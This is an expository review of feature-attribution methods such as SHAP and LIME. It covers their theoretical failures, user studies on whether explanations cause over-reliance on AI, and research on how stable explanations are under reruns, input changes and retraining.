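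Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model does not use, and this can be useful. Chen and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 people to train a model to predict death within five years without body mass index, and conditional values still gave the index some importance. This effect could help an auditor notice that a model relies on stand-ins for a characteristic that its developers deliberately left out. But the auditor cannot tell from the score alone whether the model uses the feature itself or only something correlated with it.

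This reply answers the charge that Shapley values are incoherent, but users still have to state which question they are asking, and a chart of SHAP values doesn't show which version produced it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) likewise argued that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they proposed a ten-item checklist so that studies report the ones they made.

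### A deciding feature with a score of zero

This dispute disappears when features are independent. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and later papers, Huang and Marques-Silva described failures that remain. Their standard comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient for an input if fixing those features guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. Such a set is an anchor with a precision of exactly 1. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and *irrelevant* otherwise. An irrelevant feature may still matter for other inputs.

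Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, gave an example with two independent yes/no features, each 1 half the time:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Consider the input (1,1). Its output is 1 because $x_1 = 1$, and changing $x_2$ makes no difference, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75. If $x_1$ comes first, the expected output rises to 1. If $x_2$ comes first, it rises to 1.25, and $x_1$ then brings it down to 1. The Shapley values are:

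- $x_1$: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0
- $x_2$: ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The feature that decides the output scores zero, and all the credit goes to the one that has no effect on it here.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. According to *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), an irrelevant feature can even have the largest absolute score. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) showed that the problem also occurs in a model with continuous inputs and an output that never jumps. They concluded that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP.

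How damaging this is depends on what a score is supposed to mean. The zero for $x_1$ is the sum of a push up and an equal push down, so a reader who takes it to mean "no influence" will be wrong. But SHAP divides the gap between an output and the average output, which is a different task from finding what guarantees the output. In the lender example, the lack of a stable job is enough for applicant (0,1) to be refused, so low debt is irrelevant, yet SHAP gives it +0.125. Many loan officers would accept that score, since low debt counts in an applicant's favor even when it isn't enough for approval. The table above is harder to defend, because there the deciding feature gets a score of zero. The proofs show that such cases exist in great variety, but not how often they occur in the models that people train.

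### Corrected scores

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) blames the failures on the fact that the Shapley formula counts every set of features, including some that should have no say in a feature's importance. Létoffé and colleagues kept the formula and replaced the value function:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ guarantees the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

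In their example, $x_1$ now scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. They proved that under this rule a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The rule also works for categories with no natural order, whereas ordinary SHAP needs numbers to average.

One drawback of the corrected scores is that they are never negative. Applicant (0,1) gets 1 for the job and 0 for the debt, which doesn't show that one counted against the application and the other in its favor. The corrected scores can also be harder to compute. For some kinds of logical circuit, fast algorithms can compute ordinary SHAP values exactly, but computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, which means that no fast method is known and probably none exists. A tool called nuSHAP therefore approximates them. For complex models, it checks only a sample of cases to see whether a set of features guarantees the output, so the guarantee covers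 only that sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of SHAP on eleven datasets, looking mainly at the top few features. The average similarity, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings), ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.0 for images of handwritten digits. The two tools measure different things, but the comparison doesn't establish which one a given user needs.

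A simpler repair leaves the SHAP software alone and replaces the model's output with 1 when it matches the output being explained and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six decision trees that Huang and Marques-Silva had published as counterexamples in 2024. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the altered version did so in none. The repair does not guarantee a correct ranking, however, because exact Shapley values can also misrank features in models with only two outputs.

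### Suppressor variables

Another objection to attributions, from Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues, is that a model can predict better by using a feature that has no relation to the outcome. Suppose one microphone records speech plus the hum of a machine, $x_1 = z + e$, and another beside the machine records only the hum, $x_2 = e$. The best way to recover the speech signal $z$ is to subtract the second recording from the first, $f = x_1 - x_2$. The second recording is independent of the speech, but subtracting it removes the hum from the first. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

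Suppose both signals average zero, and at some moment $z = 1$ and $e = 2$. The inputs are then 3 and 2, and the output is 1. The interventional values are 3 for the first microphone and −2 for the second. If speech and hum are normally distributed with the same variance, the conditional values are 1.25 and −0.25. A reader could wrongly conclude from either pair that a loud machine is a sign of quiet speech. In medicine, the same error could lead a researcher to mistake a measurement of background noise for a marker of disease.

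Haufe and Wilming's group would call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. That requirement is sensible for someone using a model to learn about the world, but it would be a mistake for someone checking the model, because the model does use the second microphone and would fail if that microphone broke. The example also shows a limit to Chen and colleagues' distinction, since values that are true to the data can still give credit to a feature that carries no information about the outcome on its own.

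### Additive models, where the scores are right

There is a class of models for which interventional Shapley values have a simple and correct reading. An additive model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Adding feature $i$ to any set of known features replaces the average of its term with the term's actual value and leaves the other terms alone. The change is the same in every order, so

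$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$$

Kumar and colleagues derived the linear case for independent features, where the value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) established the general link between Shapley values and additive models. The result holds for interventional values even when features are correlated, but it can fail for conditional values. In the town example, $f$ is additive, but half of the job's credit goes to the debt. SHAP is therefore most trustworthy for additive models, which need it least because people can read them directly by plotting each term.

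In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built models as sums of known terms, some of which combined several features, and tested whether explanation software recovers those terms in practice. Where a term combined two features, they compared its true contribution with the sum of the explainer's scores for both. This test is lenient, because an explainer can divide the credit within a pair badly and still pass.

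*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) measures error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of scores have the same proportions. On three real tabular datasets, covering house prices, reoffending and credit, SHAP was almost exact, with an average error never above 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On small images of handwritten digits, SHAP's error rose to 0.049, still well below LIME's 0.253. SHAPR, a variant that estimates conditional distributions, did much worse than SHAP on the housing data, with errors of 0.111 and 0.209. The argument about being true to the model would predict this, since the correct answers were the model's own terms.

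Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 artificial models with varying numbers of features and interactions. SHAP was again the best of the five explainers, but all five got worse as the models had more features and as more of those features interacted. They noted that ordinary neural networks contain more interactions than the models in their tests, and an explainer that does poorly on the simpler models is unlikely to do better on those networks.

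## Do explanations mislead the people who read them?

The studies discussed so far compare explanations with models but don't test how people respond to them. A reader may misread a correct explanation or feel reassured simply because there is one. Researchers have tested for these effects in randomized experiments, typically by showing some people an AI's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation.

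Let $a$ be the share of cases that the AI gets right, $A$ the share of its right answers that people accept, and $R$ the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one. The accuracy of people who have the AI's help is then

$$aA + (1-a)R$$

Ideally an explanation raises $R$ without lowering $A$. But accuracy can also rise because people agree with the AI more often. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an explanation that raises $A$ by 5 percentage points and lowers $R$ by 20 still adds 2.5 points to accuracy. Researchers call accepting an AI's wrong answers *over-reliance*.

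### Do explanations make people and AI more accurate together?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at earlier studies in which explanations had made people more accurate. In each study, the AI alone did better than people with the AI's help. In one, people trying to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it.

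Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers and collected results from about 100 per condition. In two of the tasks, workers decided whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, and the AI was right on 84% of these. The third task used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and the AI was right on 65%. Some workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the researchers used LIME to choose which words to highlight. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, was on the research team. For the LSAT questions, the researchers wrote short arguments themselves because they found no automatic method that gave reasonable ones.

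Every group with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't measurably improve the results further. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% on the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most people found those mistakes obvious.

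LIME's errors are probably not the main reason for these results, since highlights chosen by a person did not do significantly better. Highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low made people agree with the AI less often in those cases. But people who doubted the AI's answer still had to work out the right one, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

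### Trusting a model for the wrong reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could lead readers to approve a model they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender but left out earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three simpler summaries, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

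| What the students saw | Share of cases in which it matched the model | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

A summary can leave out race and still match the model because other features are correlated with race, just as the job-only and debt-only lenders in the town example made the same decisions. A high match rate therefore doesn't show that a summary lists the features the model uses. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations.

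Only about ten students saw each version, and the summaries described the whole model, whereas a local explanation covers one decision. The researchers also designed the misleading summaries to deceive. Even so, the differences between versions are large, and the students' written reasons show that most judged the model by whether race and gender appeared in the summary. Six other students could explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them would have deployed it.

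Readers can trust an explanation too much even when nobody designed it to deceive them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income. Each used either SHAP charts or an additive model with a plot for every feature. The researchers had planted six problems. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four participants questioned it. Another noticed the spike but wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

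Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared most important. This group found the model less reasonable than the other group did, so they were paying some attention to the charts. But they rated the explanations just as reasonable, and the model just as ready to deploy. Across all groups, about two-thirds leaned towards deploying it. People using the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people using SHAP, although the two tools were explaining different models.

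### An accurate explanation can still distract

The failures above might disappear if explanations were perfectly faithful. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ensured faithfulness by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, meaning the dollars it added for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw only its prediction.

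People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. The model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments, but seeing the coefficients did not make them follow it more closely. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. People who had seen the coefficients corrected this price less than people who had not. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

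The other two experiments suggest why. In one, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those then shown the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the other, some people saw a note about the apartment's unusual layout, and seeing the coefficients did them almost no harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the extra detail had overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. An inherently interpretable model can still overload people in this way, even though it avoids unfaithful explanations.

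### Clinicians and a biased model

A similar failure occurred among professionals in a study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Of these, 226 saw AI predictions with heatmaps as explanations, and 231 saw predictions without explanations. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that two of the nine came without AI input, to set a baseline.

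Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). It fell by 11.3% when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The heatmaps used as explanations did reveal the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

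The clinicians knew enough medicine to see that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia. But to benefit from the heatmap, they also had to recognize what the highlighted area represented, decide that the model was relying on the wrong thing, and diagnose the patient without the model's help. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) makes the same point about the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out. It argues that users may not reject a wrong answer even when the explanation is faithful to how the model reached it.

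### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people choose how much to rely on an AI by weighing the effort of checking its answer against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check. They thought this could account for the results with LSAT-style questions, where reading an argument takes about as long as working out the answer.

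Researchers tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI picked an exit and was wrong one time in five. Some participants also saw a line tracing the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The line made no difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10×10 or 25×25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25×25 mazes. In 50×50 mazes, which are slow to solve but fairly quick to check by following a line, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers. In later studies, explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check than a line.

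The maze is an unusually favorable case because a wrong answer always comes with a visibly wrong explanation. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an explanation looks sound to the reader when the AI is right, and $q_0$ the chance that it looks sound when the AI is wrong. Once the reader has seen a sound-looking explanation, the odds that the AI is right are

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{q_1}{q_0}$$

If an AI is right 80% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are 4 to 1. If its explanations look sound in 90% of cases whether the answer is right or wrong, a sound-looking explanation leaves those odds unchanged. The reader has learned nothing about the answer but may feel more confident in it. If explanations look sound for 90% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones, a sound-looking explanation raises the odds to 36 to 1. An unsound-looking one lowers them to 4 to 9, so the answer is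 more likely wrong than right.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the highlighted words appeared in the review even when the AI had misjudged it. If a review opened with praise and ended with complaints, a reader could see the highlighted opening and miss the ending. SHAP charts are usually even harder to check. A loan officer doesn't know the correct values, so almost any chart will look right unless it gives weight to an absurd or forbidden factor.

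### Factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence that heatmaps can help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 48 Siemens factory workers in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards. Every worker saw an AI's quality score and a picture of a faultless board. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the inspected board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Balanced accuracy, the average of workers' accuracy on faultless boards and their accuracy on defective ones, was 88.6% without heatmaps and 96.3% with them. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for the others, and they took no longer.

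These workers could check the marked spot against the same spot on the faultless board. However, the benefit may have little to do with understanding the AI. A score doesn't show where a fault might be, so the study compared workers who knew where to look with workers who did not. A heatmap could help in this way even if it inaccurately showed how the AI had computed its score.

In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The gain came from radiologists accepting more of the AI's correct predictions, 82.1% compared with 72.4% without heatmaps. But radiologists with heatmaps also overruled fewer of its wrong predictions, 50.8% compared with 57.7%. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the benefit was fewer false alarms.

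The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images, so $a$ was 0.9. Five errors are too few to show much about how heatmaps affect the detection of mistakes. By the formula above, accepting more right predictions added 8.7 points to the share of images that radiologists judged correctly, and overruling fewer wrong ones subtracted only 0.7. With a less accurate model, the same behavior would help less and could do harm.

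### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of help on LSAT questions and on a visual puzzle in which people choose the missing panel of a 3×3 grid. A language model wrote explanations for both tasks. The participants were university students, with 20 in each condition, and the AI was wrong on four of every ten questions.

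| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted ($A$) | Wrong answers corrected ($R$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
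| LSAT | Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The first version of the paper concluded that fluent explanations substantially reduce people's ability to recover from the AI's errors on visual puzzles. The gap between recovery rates of 16.2% and 37.5% is wide, but each rate comes from 20 students who each saw four wrong answers. A revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports p = 0.055 for the overall differences in recovery, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and no longer makes the strong claim.

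A smaller study of 27 students had similar results. Their accuracy on visual puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

On LSAT questions, by contrast, students with the language model's explanations did better than the AI, which got 60% right. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem because the reader can compare it directly with the question. The reader has to translate a written account of a visual puzzle into shapes and positions to check it. Probabilities did not help on the LSAT, where the model was often very confident in its wrong answers.

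Bansal and colleagues also gave people written arguments for LSAT answers, and found no benefit over showing the AI's confidence. This is possibly because a researcher wrote the arguments and made a logical-sounding case for each wrong answer, in the same style as the case for the right one, which would raise $q_0$. A language model's argument for its own wrong answer may contain a slip that a careful reader can find. The two studies also used different AI models and recruited different kinds of people, so only an experiment that varied the quality of the wrong arguments could show whether this explains the result.

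## How much does an explanation change when almost nothing else has?

A lender that explains the same refusal twice may give different reasons each time, though the applicant would expect them to match. The reasons can change because the software used a new random seed, because one detail of the application is slightly different, or because the lender retrained its model. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

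### Running the same explanation twice

LIME fits its linear model to random variations of the input, so a new seed produces new variations and slightly different weights. Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for any model, also relies on random samples. It usually fills in missing features from a sample of real cases, called the background, and when there are many features, it tries only some of their possible combinations.

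Small sampling errors matter most when two features are nearly tied. In the original lender example, an approved applicant with a stable job and low debt has a Shapley value of 0.375 for each feature, computed against the whole population. With a sampled background, the job's score minus the debt's score equals the share of the sample with low debt minus the share with a stable job. If 53 people in a sample of 100 have low debt and 47 have a stable job, the job leads by 0.06, although each score is off by only about 0.03. Another sample could put debt ahead and change the top reason.

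*To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduces LEAF, a set of tests for LIME and SHAP. The researchers explained each of 100 inputs 50 times, for six types of model on each of four datasets, and compared the lists of top features. Their similarity score is the number of features that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two lists of four features have three in common, they score 0.6.

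On a dataset with ten features, SHAP gave the same list every time because the software could try every combination of features. By default, the software does this only up to about 11 features, and SHAP's lists also varied on the datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features. Neural networks and support vector machines were the hardest models to explain consistently. SHAP scored slightly higher than LIME on average, but the researchers concluded that SHAP is not more stable in general.

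LEAF also tests whether an explanation works as a recipe for changing a decision. It treats the explanation's linear model $g$ as if it were the real model and finds the nearest input $x'$ at which $g(x') = 0.5$, the boundary between the two decisions. It then runs the real model $f$ on $x'$ and computes

$$1 - 2\,\big|f(x') - 0.5\big|$$

A score of 1 means that $x'$ is on the boundary. In one example, a model gave a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart risk of 0.81. The recipe from SHAP lowered systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5 and changed two other features, which reduced the predicted risk to about 0.49.

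The researchers chose that example because the recipe worked well. On the ten-feature dataset, recipes were reliable only for linear and logistic models, though SHAP's were moderately good for random forests. For neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbor models, both methods gave poor recipes. SHAP's explanations were perfectly repeatable on this dataset, but that did not make them good guides to action.

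*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested SHAP with a background of 100 cases, a size widely used in SHAP's official tutorials. For one loan applicant whom a model rejected with high confidence, one run gave the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. Another run for the same model and applicant gave savings, checking account status and credit history.

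They also found that rerunning SHAP generally changed explanations more than retraining the model did on the two datasets of about 45,000 people, and less on the two with fewer than 1,000. Retraining probably changes the model less when the dataset is larger, but a background sample of 100 is equally noisy whatever the size of the dataset it comes from.

### Changing the input slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of how sensitive an explanation is to its input. If $e(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, the local Lipschitz ratio is

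$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

This is the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input that a search can find within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. No particular value counts as good, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the ratio to compare methods.

They tested seven methods, including LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and integrated gradients. When they added faint noise to images of handwritten digits, the classifier's confidence barely moved but the explanations changed considerably. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, a change mostly invisible to people greatly altered the saliency map, while the model's confidence went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) cites a 2019 study by Ghorbani and colleagues as further evidence that many methods are very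 sensitive to the exact input.

A function of one variable shows how this can happen:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The output stays within 0.01 of $x$, so the function looks like a straight line on a graph. But its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11. At $x = 0$ the slope is 11. At $x = 0.00314$ the output has risen by only about 0.003, yet the slope is −9. A gradient explanation would show $x$ strongly raising the output at the first point and strongly lowering it at the second. The Lipschitz ratio between these two points is $20/0.00314$, or about 6,400.

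The cause is curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself changes. With many inputs, a matrix of second derivatives $H$ describes the curvature. For a small step $\delta$,

$$\text{change in gradient} \approx H\delta, \qquad \text{change in output} \approx \nabla f\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{T}H\delta$$

An image has thousands of pixels, so there are many directions in which a small step $\delta$ gives $\nabla f\cdot\delta = 0$, where $f$ is the model's output. In these directions, the change in the output shrinks with the square of the step size, while the change in the gradient shrinks only in proportion to it. A tiny step through a sharply curved region can therefore change the gradient a lot while barely changing the output.

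For methods that use random samples, the Lipschitz ratio also includes noise from the random seed. If LIME's scores change when it is rerun on the same input, dividing a change of that size by a very small distance between inputs gives a very large ratio. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME was the most sensitive method on images of digits. They attributed this to its use of pixel patches, but the ratio alone can't show how much of the sensitivity comes from sampling noise.

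### Recording the same fact in another way

A lender can record age in years or in bands, and can group race categories in several ways. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained models on census data from Virginia to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they put ages into bands and retrained the model, age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's SHAP rankings. Where age had been the top feature, it often fell by three to five places. In another test, they kept the model fixed, and putting ages into 12 bands moved age from first to fifth for one person.

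The dataset has eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only because the ranking counts each category, such as each type of occupation, as a separate feature. Retraining also changed the model, so some of the shift may reflect a real change in how the model used age.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used stricter controls. He trained a random forest on census data, froze it, and divided ages into three, five or ten bands, replacing each person's age with the midpoint of its band. He then explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people under six such schemes, and compared each change in the scores with the change from rerunning the explanation method on the original ages.

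The change in age's SHAP score exceeded this noise in all six schemes. Depending on the scheme, 45% to 94% of people had a change larger than 95% of the changes produced by rerunning, even though their predicted class stayed the same. But the rankings hardly moved, and the top three features typically stayed the same. For LIME, the change in age's raw score exceeded the noise in only two schemes. This is only weak evidence that LIME is more robust, because its scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between reruns, which makes a real change harder to detect.

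Patel also proved that, for Kernel SHAP, rounding ages before they enter a frozen model is the same as explaining the original model with a rounded input and a rounded background. With three bands of equal width, the model receives an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41. SHAP then correctly explains a different calculation, but a reader who sees only "age" on a chart cannot tell.

### Retraining the model

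Several models can be equally accurate but work differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. The job-only and debt-only models in the town example are one such pair. If retraining can produce either model, the top reason for a decision depends on which one the lender happens to get.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a theorem about this. They considered three properties that a ranking of features might have:

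- It is *faithful* if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides the order of every pair.

They assumed that training can produce two models that score some pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose the pair is job and debt, and a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts one feature first, say job. Because it is stable, it puts job first for every model. But one of the models scores debt higher, so a faithful ranking must put debt first for that model. This contradiction means no ranking can have all three properties.

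The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often retraining reverses the order of two features. Caraker and colleagues argue that each order is equally likely if two correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training method treats them alike. Correlation alone is not enough to make the order unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of the size of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, flipped only 2% of the time. In loan data from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

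To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of at least one pair of correlated features. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough to count even if neither feature matters much, so the 68% is not the share of explanations that would change after retraining.

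### From whole datasets to one person

These results mainly concern global rankings, which average the size of each feature's SHAP values over many cases. Caraker and colleagues argue that local rankings are at least as unstable on average, because averaging over people reduces noise while leaving the gap between two features the same. But the gap can differ from person to person. Suppose the job decides the outcome for half of applicants and debt for the other half. The two features would then be nearly tied overall, so tiny changes could reverse their global order even though each person's main reason stayed the same after every retraining.

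Their simulation of loan decisions is more direct evidence about local explanations. It used 10,000 applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 models, and for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which model was used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. This would matter more to an applicant who wanted to know which kind of income to increase than to one who only wanted to know that income was the problem.

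To make rankings more stable, they recommend averaging the SHAP values from at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the averages are too close to separate. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. For a flip rate of 5%, the number of models needed is roughly

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between two features' scores and $\sigma$ is how much the gap varies between models. For the most unstable breast cancer pair, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so $M$ is about 120. With 25 models this pair still flipped 29.8% of the time. The reported rate with 50 models is zero, but that is weak evidence because there were only 50 models to average.

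Averaging takes at least 25 times as much training and also changes what the explanation describes. In the town example, averaging the two models' interventional SHAP values gives an approved applicant 0.25 for each feature. This is a fair summary of the models the lender might have trained, but it attributes part of the approval to debt even if the model that made the decision did not use debt.

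Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, went further and averaged explanations from a nearest-neighbor model, a random forest and a neural network. They consider an input's explanation more trustworthy when it agrees with the explanations of similar inputs. An average over three such different models describes any one of them even less accurately.

### Should an explanation of an unstable model be stable?

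Defenders of these methods can reply that if a model's behavior changes sharply from one input to the next, a faithful explanation should change too. The strength of this reply depends on the source of the instability.

When the model, the input and the background distribution are fixed, the exact Shapley values are fixed too. If two runs that differ only in their random seed give different values, at least one of them contains an error. The same is true of LIME once the user has chosen how to generate and weight the variations of the input.

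The reply is largely right when the model has been retrained. A model that uses the job and a model that uses the debt should have different explanations. The instability is useful because it shows that the lender's data did not determine which feature to use. It is a problem mainly when someone reads one model's explanation as a fact about what makes borrowers repay.

How stable an explanation should be under small changes to the input depends on what the reader wants to know. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer tracing a fault may want to see every influence, even erratic ones. Someone trying to understand both the model and the thing it predicts needs the influences that persist among similar inputs, and may need an explanation that is more stable than the model. In the ripple example, a slope of −9 is correct at one point, but raising $x$ by 1 would raise the output by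 about 1. The gradient accurately describes the effect of extremely small changes, which few people affected by a decision would ask about.

They also found that LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than gradient methods. LIME averages over a neighborhood, which should smooth out small fluctuations in the model's output, so some of its instability probably comes from the method itself, not just from the model.

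### Repairs and their costs

Taking more samples reduces the noise from the seed, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, point out that each query to a model in the cloud may cost money. Hwang, Lee and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases once with SHAP.

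Software can keep drawing samples until a statistical test indicates that the order of the top features is unlikely to change. This avoids wasted work on easy cases. But if two features are exactly tied, like the job and debt of the approved applicant, more samples will never reveal a true order, so the software also needs a limit on the number of samples and a way to report ties.

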